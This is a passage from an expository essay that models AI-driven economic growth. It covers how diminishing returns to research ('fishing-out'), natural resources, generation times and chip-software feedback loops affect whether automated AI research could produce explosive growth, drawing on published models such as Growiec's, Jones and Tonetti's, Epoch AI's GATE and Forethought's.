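But ideas still feed back into hardware growth when better chips are counted as more hardware. If a manufacturer learns to make a chip twice as powerful at the same cost, the same investment buys twice as much hardware. Ideas have therefore raised dK/dt, although A does not appear directly in Growiec's equation for it. This effect ends only at the physical limit, so it matters how far away that limit is.

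Past improvements suggest the distance can be very large. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the energy computers need for a given amount of calculation has halved every year and a half for 60 years, about a trillion-fold improvement. They add that constraints on making chips smaller have already slowed progress, and that practical limits may be reached long before the thermodynamic ones. They also think the gains from making vehicles and industrial machinery move faster are already largely exhausted.

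If physics allowed the machines in the last example to become only eight times as productive, hardware growth would rise from 5 to 40 per cent a year and then stay there. The economy would reach this limit in 35 years with φ at zero, about 53 years with φ at −1 and 70 years with φ at −2. Growiec's conclusion would still hold at the end, because fishing-out would not change the final growth rate. But fishing-out would delay reaching that rate by decades, a much larger loss than in the robot economy, where growth is fast from the beginning.

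### Scarce natural resources

Other economists have placed fewer restrictions on what ideas can improve. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied AI that automates both production and research. They stressed that tasks machines cannot do may hold back growth, but found that fully automating both activities could make growth explosive. Trammell and Korinek extend this analysis by letting ideas raise the productivity of all inputs. They find that, without significant limits on natural resources, output reaches infinity in finite time however strong fishing-out is. This result requires that machines can replace people readily in production and at least moderately well in research.

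Natural resources change the answer. Suppose production also needs land or minerals in fixed supply, and the elasticity of substitution between them and machines is one. Let ρ be the percentage by which output would rise if the supply of these resources rose by 1 per cent. In Trammell and Korinek's model, growth is then explosive only if

λ / (ρ·(1−φ)) > 1

If the left-hand side equals one, output grows exponentially. If it is smaller, growth continues but its rate falls towards zero, even though machines do all the work. The table shows how low φ must be for that to happen.

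| Importance of fixed resources, ρ | Growth fades if φ is below (λ = 1) | Growth fades if φ is below (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −9 | −4 |
| 20% | −4 | −1.5 |
| 33% | −2 | −0.5 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 |

As machines multiply, each has less land and fewer minerals to work with, so ideas must improve fast enough to compensate. Moderate fishing-out therefore does no lasting harm if fixed resources play a small part in production, but it can end sustained growth if they play a large one. If machines can replace the fixed resource only up to a limit, and new ideas cannot make it more productive, output stops growing whatever the value of φ.

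This problem does not arise in Growiec's model because the model leaves out natural resources. Growiec and colleagues treat energy and raw materials as free and unlimited, giving solar energy as an example, and leave a fuller treatment for later work. The claim that fishing-out does not affect long-run growth depends on this simplification as much as on full automation.

### When people remain the bottleneck

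Fishing-out matters far more under partial automation. In the laboratory where only people can judge results, extra robots soon stop helping. With a constant population, Growiec's research equation approaches

dA/dt = c·A^φₛ − ω·A

where c is a constant that includes the number of people and their skills, and ω is the decay rate of knowledge. Hardware no longer appears. The economy can still accumulate machines, but the extra ones soon have too few people to direct them. Production has the same bottleneck, so output can grow in the long run only as fast as ideas.

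Without decay, the stock of ideas grows in proportion to t^(1/(1−φₛ)) for any φₛ below one. It has no upper limit, but its growth rate falls towards zero. When φₛ is −1, the stock grows in proportion to the square root of time, so reaching three times a given level takes about nine times as long as reaching that level.

This is the same slowdown as in the battery field, where, with an exponent of −1 and a constant staff, the first doubling took 75 years and the second took 300. But in the fully automated robot economy, ideas eventually double every 5.5 years despite the same fishing-out.

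Knowledge decay then brings growth to a stop. Suppose discoveries initially add 2 per cent a year to the idea stock, but society also loses 0.5 per cent of its knowledge each year. As the stock grows, new discoveries add a smaller percentage while the percentage lost stays the same. With φₛ at −1, the two cancel at twice the initial stock, so the stock never rises above that level. By year 75 it has grown by about 61 per cent, compared with 100 per cent without decay. If society loses 2 per cent a year instead, the stock never grows.

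*Industry 4.0?* finds that under partial automation, machines and ideas can together sustain exponential growth if φₛ is 1 or more, even with a constant population. If φₛ is below 1 and the population is constant, growth fades. This can happen without fishing-out, as long as ideas get harder to find in the weaker sense. A growing population would keep growth from fading to zero, as in Jones's model.

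Workers' share of income falls towards zero under full automation. It rises towards 100 per cent under partial automation with φₛ below one and no decay, because human thinking becomes the scarcest input in the economy.

### Tasks that stay slow to automate

An economy that automates its tasks one after another lies between these two extremes. Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate such an economy for the United States in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Production and research use the same tasks. People can do each task, and so can machines if they are productive enough. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so the tasks that the economy does worst, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", hold back the rest.

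Even perfect automation of some tasks raises output by a limited amount, because the tasks that still take time act as weak links. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output. If machines became infinitely productive at every task that software now performs, output would rise by only about 2 per cent. If they became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of output, output would rise by 50 per cent.

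The simulations set φ to −2, well inside the fishing-out range, and cover three scenarios. In the baseline, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the second, machines eventually perform every task. In the third, people keep 3 per cent of tasks for ever.

Growth becomes explosive in the full-automation case and, more surprisingly, in the baseline. If people keep 3 per cent of tasks, growth accelerates for decades and then falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. But for the next 75 years, income per person follows nearly the same path in all three cases. In the baseline, income per person is only 4 per cent above its previous trend in 2040 and 19 per cent above it in 2060.

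For the baseline, Jones and Tonetti derive a number, Φ, that determines whether growth explodes:

Φ = λ/(1−φ) × (θ_ℓ + θ_k·s_K/(1−s_K))

θ_k is the percentage by which a 1 per cent rise in the idea stock improves machines at a given task, which they set at 6.35. θ_ℓ is the same figure for people, 0.5. s_K is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, which settles at 37 per cent. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, Φ is about 1.4, and growth is explosive whenever Φ exceeds one.

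In this formula, fishing-out can determine whether growth explodes, which it does not do in Growiec's fully automated economy. If the other figures stay the same, a φ below about −3.2 brings Φ below one and prevents the explosion. With φ at −5, for example, Φ is 0.7. Growth then depends on population again, and if the population grows at 1 per cent a year, income per person eventually grows at about 2.3 per cent a year.

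However, their φ of −2 is not comparable with φ in Growiec's model, because they measure ideas differently. In their model, a 1 per cent rise in the idea stock makes machines 6.35 per cent more productive at a task. If A measured machines' productivity at a task, the same equations would give a spillover exponent of about 0.5, with no fishing-out. If it measured people's productivity, the exponent would be −5. The explosion in their baseline therefore shows that research can become much harder by one measure while machines improve quickly by another. It does not show that growth survives severe fishing-out in machine productivity.

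The numbers are also provisional. Jones and Tonetti describe the paper as "very preliminary" and say its weakest part is their use of ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated in the past. The simulations assume that automation continues its historical pattern, which AI may break. When Jones and Tonetti add a one-time 25 per cent rise in research productivity, income after 20 years is 22 per cent above trend instead of 4 per cent. But slow progress in the first decades would not be surprising even if AI were improving quickly, because output depends on the tasks that are still hard to automate.

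### How fast would an automated economy grow?

Growiec and Prettner expect the stock of machines to grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year, and output growth to rise towards that rate. At 25 per cent, output would double in less than three years, whereas Growiec and colleagues put the doubling time of world output at 20 to 30 years.

The figure comes from extrapolating Moore's Law and assuming that output will keep pace with hardware. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that electricity grids, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation could slow growth, and that fusion power or quantum computing could speed it up. They regard these possibilities as too speculative to change the baseline.

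The formula g = s·α·a_K − μ gives a rough check. Jones and Tonetti use a capital stock worth three years of output, an investment rate of 20 per cent and a depreciation rate of 5 per cent. If machines did all the work but each dollar of capital produced no more than it does today, growth would be 0.2 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 1.7 per cent a year. So full automation brings rapid growth only if better software makes each machine far more productive than it is now.

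How much more depends on the elasticity of substitution. The next table uses the same investment and wear rates and the assumption that hardware and software initially contribute equally to output.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling on output per machine, relative to today | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 8% |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 22% |
| 0.83 | 30 times | 190% |

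These calculations are illustrative rather than forecasts, and nobody could build factories and power stations fast enough to match the last row. But they show that full automation alone does not imply 20 to 30 per cent, since the result is much lower with an elasticity of 0.5 and much higher with the 0.83 that Growiec and colleagues use.

The historical growth rate of hardware also came from research, which is awkward for a theory in which long-run growth comes only from accumulating machines. Chips became more powerful under Moore's Law because engineers kept finding better designs and manufacturing methods, and Growiec's definitions count the result as more hardware. If fishing-out slows research into chips, hardware may not keep growing at 20 to 30 per cent, in which case output would also grow more slowly.

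## What changes when better software enlarges the machine research workforce?

Growiec's equation uses a single exponent for two effects of better software on research: the remaining problems get harder, and the same computers do more research thinking. Most analyses of AI-driven research separate these effects. They use the exponent φ for the difficulty of research, as Jones did, and count the extra thinking as extra researchers. Under this approach, software grows more slowly than the computers that run it only if r, the returns to research effort, is below one half. It grows faster than the computers if r is between one half and one, and explosively if r is above one.

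### Research effort as software times compute

Suppose an AI company has enough computing power, or compute, to run 1,000 copies of a program that does research as well as a human. The copies then find a way to run the program with half as much computation, so the company can run 2,000 copies on the same computers. Just as the software in Growiec's factories was A·K, research effort is therefore software quality multiplied by compute, C:

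E = A·C

The standard idea production function becomes

dA/dt = δ·A^φ·(A·C)^λ

Software quality now appears twice, in the spillover term A^φ as before and in (A·C)^λ, where it enlarges the workforce.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply this model to a company whose compute stays constant. They give two reasons why effort might rise in proportion to A. If progress makes programs need less compute to run, doubling efficiency doubles the number of copies, as in the example. If progress instead makes training more efficient, the company gets more capable programs rather than more of them. Effort then rises in proportion only if each gain in capability has the same effect as an equal gain in the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

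### The growth rate of software

Dividing the research equation by A gives the growth rate of software:

g_A = δ·C^λ·A^(−(β−λ))

With a fixed human workforce, a 1 per cent rise in the idea stock lowers the growth rate by β per cent. Here it lowers the rate by only β − λ per cent, because the larger workforce offsets part of the rise in difficulty. If compute grows at the rate g_C, the growth rate of g_A is

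λ·g_C − (β − λ)·g_A

When β is greater than λ, software growth settles where the two terms cancel:

g_A = λ·g_C/(β − λ) = g_C·r/(1 − r)

The second version comes from dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by β.

Adding up the rounds of feedback gives the same result. If r is 0.5, a 1 per cent rise in compute eventually improves software by 0.5 per cent. The better software enlarges the workforce by 0.5 per cent, which improves software by another 0.25 per cent, and so on. The gains add up to 1 per cent, the same as the rise in compute. If r is 0.8, the gains are 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 per cent and so on, totalling 4 per cent. If r is one or more, the gains never get smaller and their sum has no limit.

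The table assumes that compute grows at 25 per cent a year.

| r | β if λ = 1 | Growth rate of software | Growth rate of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 10.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 100% | 125% |

Small differences in r matter most when r is close to one. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.4 increases software growth from about 11 to 17 per cent a year, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases growth from 100 to 225 per cent.

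As in Growiec's model, growth may take decades to reach these long-run rates. If software starts out growing at 2 per cent a year and λ is 1, after ten years it grows at 8 per cent a year if r is 0.3 and 20 per cent if r is 0.8, so data from the first decade would be of little help in estimating r.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures the feedback with a "recursive reproduction number". The name recalls the number that epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects. Burtsev's formula is

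R = χ·a/σ

Here a measures how strongly more capable AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next AI system, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Because Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, χ·a equals λ and σ equals β if the exponents are constant, so R equals r.

Compute is not part of r, so Burtsev concludes that a company can make rapid progress by buying more computers even if the feedback is weak, and that rapid progress is poor evidence of an explosion. In the table's example, with r at 0.8, software grows at 100 per cent a year, about the recent pace for language models, but only as long as compute keeps expanding.

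### What happens if compute stops growing

With constant compute and r below one, software quality keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call this "fizzling out" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the following table, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes one year.

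| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 years | 25 years | 128 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 years | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1.25 | 0.87 years | 0.76 years | 0.66 years |

The slowdown is gentle when r is close to one. Ten doublings, or roughly a 1,000-fold improvement, take about 25 years if r is 0.8 and more than 1,000 years if r is 0.5.

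If r is one, the larger workforce exactly offsets the harder problems, and software grows at a constant rate. If r is 1.25, each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 7.7 years, so the equation gives infinite software quality at a finite date. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r for AI research above one, although the uncertainty is large.

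When λ is 1 or less, r can exceed one only if φ is positive. Any fishing-out in Jones's sense therefore rules out an explosion driven by software alone. An explosion is still possible if research also speeds up the building of computers, as in the earlier case where ideas improved hardware, and as can happen in models with several research sectors. The formula r/(1 − r) treats the growth of compute as given.

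### Translating between φ and φₛ

When software limits research in Growiec's model, new ideas per year are proportional to A^φₛ·K. If λ is 1, the equation with E = A·C makes them proportional to A^(1+φ)·C. If research uses a constant share of all hardware, C and K grow at the same rate, and the two equations match when

φₛ = 1 + φ

The extra 1 represents the workforce that better software adds. Growiec's formula, g/(1 − φₛ), then becomes g/(β − 1), which equals g·r/(1 − r) when λ is 1. His condition for fishing-out, φₛ below zero, requires φ below −1, β above 2 and r below one half. Software grows more slowly than compute exactly when this condition holds.

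The next table compares the two models with λ at 1 and hardware growing at 25 per cent.

| φ | β | r | φₛ | Software growth if E = A·C | Software growth in Growiec's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Explosive | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Rises without limit | 25% |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| −2 | 3 | 0.33 | −1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
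| −3 | 4 | 0.25 | −2 | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The row for φ = −0.5 shows why the choice of exponent matters. Each doubling of software quality reduces discoveries per researcher by 29 per cent, which is fishing-out in Jones's sense. But it also doubles the number of researchers, so total discoveries rise by 41 per cent, and Growiec would not call this fishing-out.

The models agree when φₛ is zero or negative, because software is then the scarce input in both. They disagree above zero, where hardware limits research in Growiec's model. The equation E = A·C has no separate requirement for experiments, so a lack of equipment never limits what extra copies of the program can do.

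Suppose β is 3.1, close to Jones's rough figure for the whole American economy, and hardware grows at 25 per cent a year. If better software enlarges the research workforce, ideas grow at g/2.1, or about 12 per cent a year. If research effort depends on hardware alone, they grow at g/3.1, or about 8 per cent. Someone who put Jones's φ of −2.1 directly into Growiec's formula would wrongly get 8 per cent, because the matching φₛ is −1.1. Growiec did not make this comparison. His 2022 equation restricts φ to between zero and one, and extending it to −2.1 assumes the same relationship holds when past ideas make research harder.

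### Duplicated work can also make software lag

Software can grow more slowly than compute without fishing-out in Growiec's sense, if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. For example, let λ be 0.5 and β be 1.2. With E = A·C, the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ·A^0.3·C^0.5

The exponent on A, 1 − β + λ, is positive, so the same computers make more discoveries as software improves. But r is only about 0.42, so software grows about 71 per cent as fast as compute. If compute grows at 25 per cent a year, software grows at about 18 per cent.

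The lag comes from the exponent on C, because doubling the number of computers raises the number of discoveries by only 41 per cent. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.2, r would be 0.83 and software would grow five times as fast as compute.

Software grows more slowly than compute whenever β is greater than 2λ. This can happen without fishing-out in either Jones's or Growiec's sense, for example when λ is 0.4 and β is 0.9.

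### Does research effort rise one for one with software?

The thresholds at one half and one depend on the assumption that a 1 per cent improvement in software raises research effort by exactly 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with a more general condition. They add up all the ways better software affects the number of new discoveries, including by making the remaining problems harder and AI researchers more capable. With other inputs held constant, progress accelerates if a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the number of new discoveries by more than 1 per cent in total.

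Let κ be the percentage by which research effort rises when software improves by 1 per cent. The general condition is then κ·r > 1, and below that threshold the long-run growth rate is

g_A = g_C·r/(1 − κ·r)

If κ is 1, this is the earlier formula. If κ is 0, better software adds nothing to research effort and ideas grow at r·g_C, which is the case that gave g/3.1.

| r | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
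|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.5% | 8.8% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 33% | 100% |

These growth rates again assume that compute grows at 25 per cent. The value of κ makes little difference when r is 0.3, because research is so difficult that a larger workforce adds few discoveries, but it changes the growth rate fivefold when r is 0.8. Disagreements about how much software enlarges the workforce therefore matter most where fishing-out is weak or absent.

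A shortage of compute for experiments could lower κ, since extra copies would have to wait to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues also list human labour, data and training compute as possible bottlenecks, and note that the feedback may weaken as these become scarce. In that case, κ might start near one and fall towards zero, even if new ideas became no harder to find.

But κ could also be above one. Chan and colleagues point out that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If more capable programs make discoveries that no number of weaker copies could make, counting copies understates the gain from better software. If κ were 1.25, any r above 0.8 would be enough for an explosion.

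The strength of the feedback may also differ between a company and the whole industry. Burtsev shows that progress can amplify itself across a group of companies even if it would die out in each one alone. Suppose each of three companies has a reproduction number of 0.6, and each improvement also contributes 0.25 to research at each of the other two. Together, the three have a reproduction number of 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25, or 1.1. A low r measured inside one company would not include what the companies contribute to each other's research.

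### Exponents that change as software improves

All the formulas so far treat λ and β as constant, however good the software becomes. This keeps the mathematics simple, but the results are hard to believe at extreme values. Even with severe fishing-out, constant exponents never bring progress to a stop. With r above one, they imply infinite progress in a finite time. Chan and colleagues call this impossible, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and computers can run only so fast. So once the workforce is large enough, extra copies must stop adding much, which means λ falls.

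β may also rise as software approaches the best possible program. In one version of Burtsev's model, difficulty increases in inverse proportion to the remaining distance on a logarithmic scale. When software has covered half the distance, β has doubled, and when it has covered 90 per cent, β is ten times its initial value.

Suppose the best possible program is a million times better than today's, r starts at 1.5, and λ and κ stay at 1. Growth is explosive at first, but r falls to one when software has improved 100-fold, because 100-fold is a third of the way to a million-fold on a logarithmic scale. After that, software still improves faster than compute if compute keeps growing slowly and the adjustment has time to work. At a 10,000-fold improvement, r falls to one half, and the long-run growth rate it implies drops below that of compute. As software nears the limit, its growth falls to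 zero. One field can therefore pass through all three ranges of r without any change in the rules of research.

Burtsev's simulations show that feedback can speed up progress considerably even when it is too weak to cause an explosion. Capability takes 96 years to cover 80 per cent of the distance to its limit without feedback, 74 years with weak feedback that keeps the reproduction number below one throughout, and five years with the strongest feedback simulated. The limit is the same in all three cases. These figures are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the strength of feedback and the rise in difficulty to illustrate different patterns, and says that no direct estimates yet constrain them.

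A new way to build AI could raise the limit by making a far better program possible. The remaining distance would then grow, and β would fall again. Burtsev therefore expects that progress could come in several bursts, each ending as researchers exhaust the current approach.

### The time between generations of AI

The equations also assume that every improvement immediately helps produce the next one. In practice, a company has to train, test and deploy a new AI system before the system can do research. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), argues that this delay changes the conditions for explosive growth.

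He calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the "generation time". If it never falls below some minimum, a company can complete only a finite number of generations before any given date. Each generation adds a finite improvement, however large, so software quality cannot become infinite by that date, though it can still grow faster than any exponential.

For software quality to become infinite at a finite date, infinitely many generations must fit into a finite time. If the first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into 24 months. But if the second takes 12/2 months, the third 12/3 months, the fourth 12/4 months and so on, the total has no limit, because generation time approaches zero too slowly. Ord shows that if the generations do fit into a finite time, even small improvements are enough, provided that they add up without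 limit.

Burtsev's equation includes a delay that similarly limits speed. When r is above one and research is very fast, a small percentage lead in software quality grows at a rate of at most ln(r)/τ, where τ is the delay. Suppose r is 1.5 and the delay is six months. A company's 1 per cent lead can then grow to at most 1.5 per cent after six months and 2.25 per cent after a year. More computers cannot raise this limit unless they shorten the delay.

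For r below one, the delay makes much less difference. When software grows at a constant rate, the version from six months ago is always the same fraction of today's. Using the older version therefore lowers research effort by a constant percentage and leaves the long-run growth rate at g_C·r/(1 − r). A six-month delay makes software reach each level six months later if r is 0.5 and two years later if r is 0.8. Ord's argument therefore weakens the case for an infinite explosion, but it does not change how far fishing-out makes software lag behind compute.

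Companies may be able to shorten generations. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, but that a company can keep improving an existing program after its main training, or reach the same capability with less training. They say it is unclear how far these methods can go. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time for the whole loop could approach zero. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while generations get shorter, settle at a much faster exponential rate once they reach their minimum length, and then slow as software approaches its limit.

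He does not think this makes rapid AI progress safe. If AI merely made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year. He also grants that equations with an infinity in them can describe growth well until growth hits some limit.

### Whether r can predict an explosion

Ord has a further objection, which would apply even without delays. In the standard model, r above one always leads to infinite software quality at a finite date, but this follows from using powers of A. He considers a different equation:

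dA/dt = A·log A

Here a 1 per cent improvement in software always raises the number of discoveries by more than 1 per cent, so the growth rate keeps rising. But the excess over 1 per cent shrinks as software improves, and software quality remains finite at every date. Such an equation could apply if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers.

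Ord accepts that this is a narrow possibility, which even a little fishing-out or duplicated work could eliminate. His broader argument is harder to dismiss. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on how research responds to software quality at every future level, but researchers can measure that response only at levels already reached. A measured r above one is evidence for an explosion and a measured r below one is evidence against it, but neither is conclusive. Ord recommends also tracking whether the response is strengthening or weakening, and how quickly generation times are falling.

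## Does fishing-out also slow hardware?

The formula g_C·r/(1 − r) takes the growth of compute as given, but part of that growth comes from research. Compute grows when manufacturers build more machines and when engineers design better ones, such as a chip that does twice as many calculations for the same price. Chip design has its own returns to research and may also be subject to fishing-out. If good designs become harder to find, compute grows more slowly, and so does the software research that runs on it.

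Growiec counts both extra chips and better chips in K, so any comparison of software with hardware is partly a comparison of two research fields. When machines do all research, progress in each field also helps the other, because better chips run more copies of the research software and better software designs better chips. Chan and colleagues point out that a weak version of this loop already exists, since better chips power better chip-design tools.

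### A model with two research fields

Let A be the quality of software, H the quality of chips and M the number of machines. Machine research effort is then

E = A·H·M

Hardware in Growiec's sense, K, is H·M. Suppose that constant shares of the machines work on software and on chips, and that the fields have returns to research of r_S and r_H. As in the one-field model, growth is steady when the gain from rising effort cancels the drag from rising difficulty. Each field then grows at its own r times the growth rate of effort, g_E:

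g_A = r_S·g_E

g_H = r_H·g_E

Effort grows at the sum of the growth rates of software, chip quality and the number of machines, g_M. Substituting the two equations into that sum gives

g_E = g_M/(1 − r_S − r_H)

This derivation and the numbers below are illustrations, not published results. If r_S is 0.4, r_H is 0.3 and factories increase the number of machines by 10 per cent a year, then research effort grows at 33 per cent a year, software at 13 per cent and chip quality at 10 per cent. Total hardware grows at 20 per cent, half of it from extra machines and half from better designs.

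The next table keeps r_S at 0.4 and the growth in machines at 10 per cent, and varies the returns to chip research.

| r_H | Chip quality | Total hardware | Software | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 12% | 8% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 40% | 100% |

Low returns in chip research slow hardware and software in the same proportion, so software grows at two-thirds of the hardware rate in every row. If g is the growth rate of total hardware, software's growth rate g_A is g·r_S/(1 − r_S), which is the one-field formula. Research in both fields affects how fast hardware and software grow, but the ratio of the two growth rates depends only on software research.

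The formula for g_E also has no steady solution once r_S + r_H reaches one. Above one, growth is explosive, even if neither field could produce explosive growth alone and nobody builds extra machines. If r_S and r_H are both 0.6 and λ is 1, then β is 1.67 and φ is −0.67, so both fields suffer from fishing-out in Jones's sense. If only software doubles in quality, the research workforce doubles, but a workforce of any given size achieves 31 per cent of its former growth rate, so software growth falls to 63 per cent of its earlier rate. If chips double in quality too, the workforce quadruples, and growth in both fields rises to 126 per cent of its earlier rate.

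Suppose each field starts by growing at 10 per cent a year. The first doubling takes 6.2 years and the second 4.9, and the equations reach infinity after 30 years. Fishing-out in Jones's sense rules out an explosion in software alone when λ is 1 or less, but not in software and chips together.

### Chips and software in Epoch AI's model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives chips and software separate equations in *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI automation could affect the world economy. Chip efficiency, H, is the number of calculations per year that a dollar of hardware buys. It follows

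(dH/dt)/H = θ_H·H^(−φ_H)·I_H^λ_H

where I_H is yearly spending on chip research and θ_H is a constant. Software efficiency has an equation of the same form.

φ_H is easy to misread. It corresponds to the difficulty exponent, β, because the left-hand side is a growth rate and the exponent has a minus sign, so a positive value means that progress gets harder. Epoch AI calls every positive value "fishing out", and Ord also uses the term this broadly, but fishing-out in Jones's sense would require a φ_H above one.

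Epoch AI's default values are far below that, at 0.077 for chips and 0.32 for software. In Jones's notation, φ is 0.92 for chips and 0.68 for software. Each doubling of chip efficiency lowers the growth rate a given budget can achieve by about 5 per cent, and each doubling of software efficiency lowers it by about 20 per cent.

In *GATE*, chip efficiency initially grows at 27.5 per cent a year and software efficiency at 70 per cent. The default λ is 0.14 in both fields. Leaving aside upper limits, spending would have to grow by 15 per cent a year to sustain the initial pace in chip research, and by 160 per cent a year in software research. On these values, software is more likely to slow down.

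Epoch AI bases its defaults on a few estimates. It sets returns to research at 5.2 for chips, from Tom Davidson's analysis of graphics processors sold between 2006 and 2022, and at 1.25 for software, from Erdil and colleagues. It divides a λ of 0.4, based on the chess program Stockfish, by these returns to get the difficulty exponents. It then lowers λ to 0.14 because the model measures research by money spent, and research labour rises less than proportionally with spending.

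As a result, the returns in the simulation are about 1.8 for chips and 0.44 for software, roughly a third of the original estimates. The reduction makes sense while laboratories compete for a limited number of engineers. It is probably too pessimistic for full automation, when a laboratory with more money can buy more machines.

The original estimates also help to explain why software has recently improved faster than chips, even though ideas get harder to find more quickly in software. Sustaining growth of 70 per cent a year in software, where returns are 1.25, requires research effort to grow by 56 per cent a year. Sustaining 27.5 per cent in chips, where returns are 5.2, requires only about 5 per cent. Software may therefore have improved faster because its research workforce grew much faster. If machines did both kinds of research, the two workforces could grow at the same rate. Chips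 would then eventually improve about four times as fast as software, assuming the same λ in both fields, until they approached physical limits.

### Why better chips take longer to help

A company can install a better program on every computer it already owns, but a better chip design benefits only the machines that factories build afterwards. *GATE* includes this difference through the equation

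dQ/dt = I_q·H − δ_Q·Q

Q is the stock of compute, I_q is investment in new machines and δ_Q is the fraction of compute that wears out or becomes obsolete each year, about 30 per cent. Software efficiency multiplies all of Q, while H multiplies only new investment.

If chip efficiency doubled overnight, with investment unchanged and the stock of compute previously steady, that stock would eventually double. But only 26 per cent of the gain would arrive within a year, half within 2.3 years and 78 per cent within five. Doubling software efficiency would double effective compute immediately. In steady growth, the hardware delay lowers the amount of compute without changing its growth rate. The delay matters more when chip design accelerates, because the average machine then falls further behind the newest one.

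Expanding compute quickly is also expensive. With the default values, supply bottlenecks make it 3.75 times as expensive to add 50% to the world's compute in a year, and ten times as expensive to double it. Epoch AI bases the timescale for these costs on chip factories, which take 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to the start of production.

The cost formula depends on the amount of compute added, so it gives a design that makes each chip twice as powerful the same cost as doubling the number of chips. That is reasonable if the new design needs a new factory, but if an existing factory can produce it, the formula overstates the cost.

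Finally, both kinds of efficiency have a ceiling. By default, chips can become 100,000 times as efficient as today's, but users can set this limit anywhere from 1,000 to 10 million times. As in Burtsev's model, the growth rate is proportional to the remaining distance to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, so the default ceiling halves the growth rate of chip efficiency by the time chips have improved about 300-fold. Epoch AI calls the software ceiling highly speculative, and gives it as 10,000-fold in one place and 100,000-fold in another.

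These limits can slow hardware even when φ_H is close to zero. Hardware progress in the model is also slower because the equations measure research input in money, so better AI speeds up research only by making more money available for it. A dollar of research spending buys no extra effort when AI researchers become cheaper or more capable, which means the model leaves out the direct loop in E = A·H·M.

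### Adding up the feedback loops

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), which the research group Forethought presents as a rough note, includes that direct loop. It considers three ways AI could improve AI: writing better software, designing better chips, and using robots to build more chips. For each, Forethought guesses r and the probability that progress would accelerate once AI does the work. The probabilities leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

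| Feedback loop | Forethought's view of r | Probability of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | About 65% |
| Chip production | Robustly above 1 | About 80% |
| Software and chip technology | Sum of the two | About 75% |
| All three | Sum of the three | About 90% |

For chip technology, Forethought starts with an r of 5 from Davidson's earlier work and assumes that human thinking makes up 60 per cent of the inputs to chip research, which reduces r to 3. It doubles this to 6, because better chips both run more AI researchers and allow companies to train more capable ones. It then lowers the figure to 4 to allow for rising difficulty, and further still because experts warn that current chip technology is approaching its limits.

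The doubling is the least certain step, since nobody has measured how much extra research a more capable AI system is worth. The starting figure and the one in *GATE* both come from Davidson's work, so they are not independent evidence that returns in chip research are high.

Chip production works differently. If twice as many robots build twice as many robots, r is 1 even without any new ideas. In the two-field model, the number of machines then becomes a third output of machine effort, with returns r_M, and growth is explosive if

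r_S + r_H + r_M > 1

With r_M at 1, any positive returns in software or chip research are enough for growth to explode. In the earlier model where ideas improved hardware, growth therefore exploded no matter how severe fishing-out was. If scarce minerals reduced r_M to 0.8, software and chip research would together have to contribute more than 0.2. Forethought expects innovation to make up for such scarcity, as it has in the past.

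The combined probabilities are lower than they would be if the loops were independent. If the software and chip-technology loops had independent chances of 50 and 65 per cent, the probability that at least one was strong enough on its own would be 82.5 per cent, and adding their returns could only raise it. Forethought points out that the loops can fail for the same reasons. If research depends mainly on things other than thinking, more intelligence will help little in any of them. If extra compute adds little intelligence, both better chips and more chips lose much of their value.

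### When partial automation is enough

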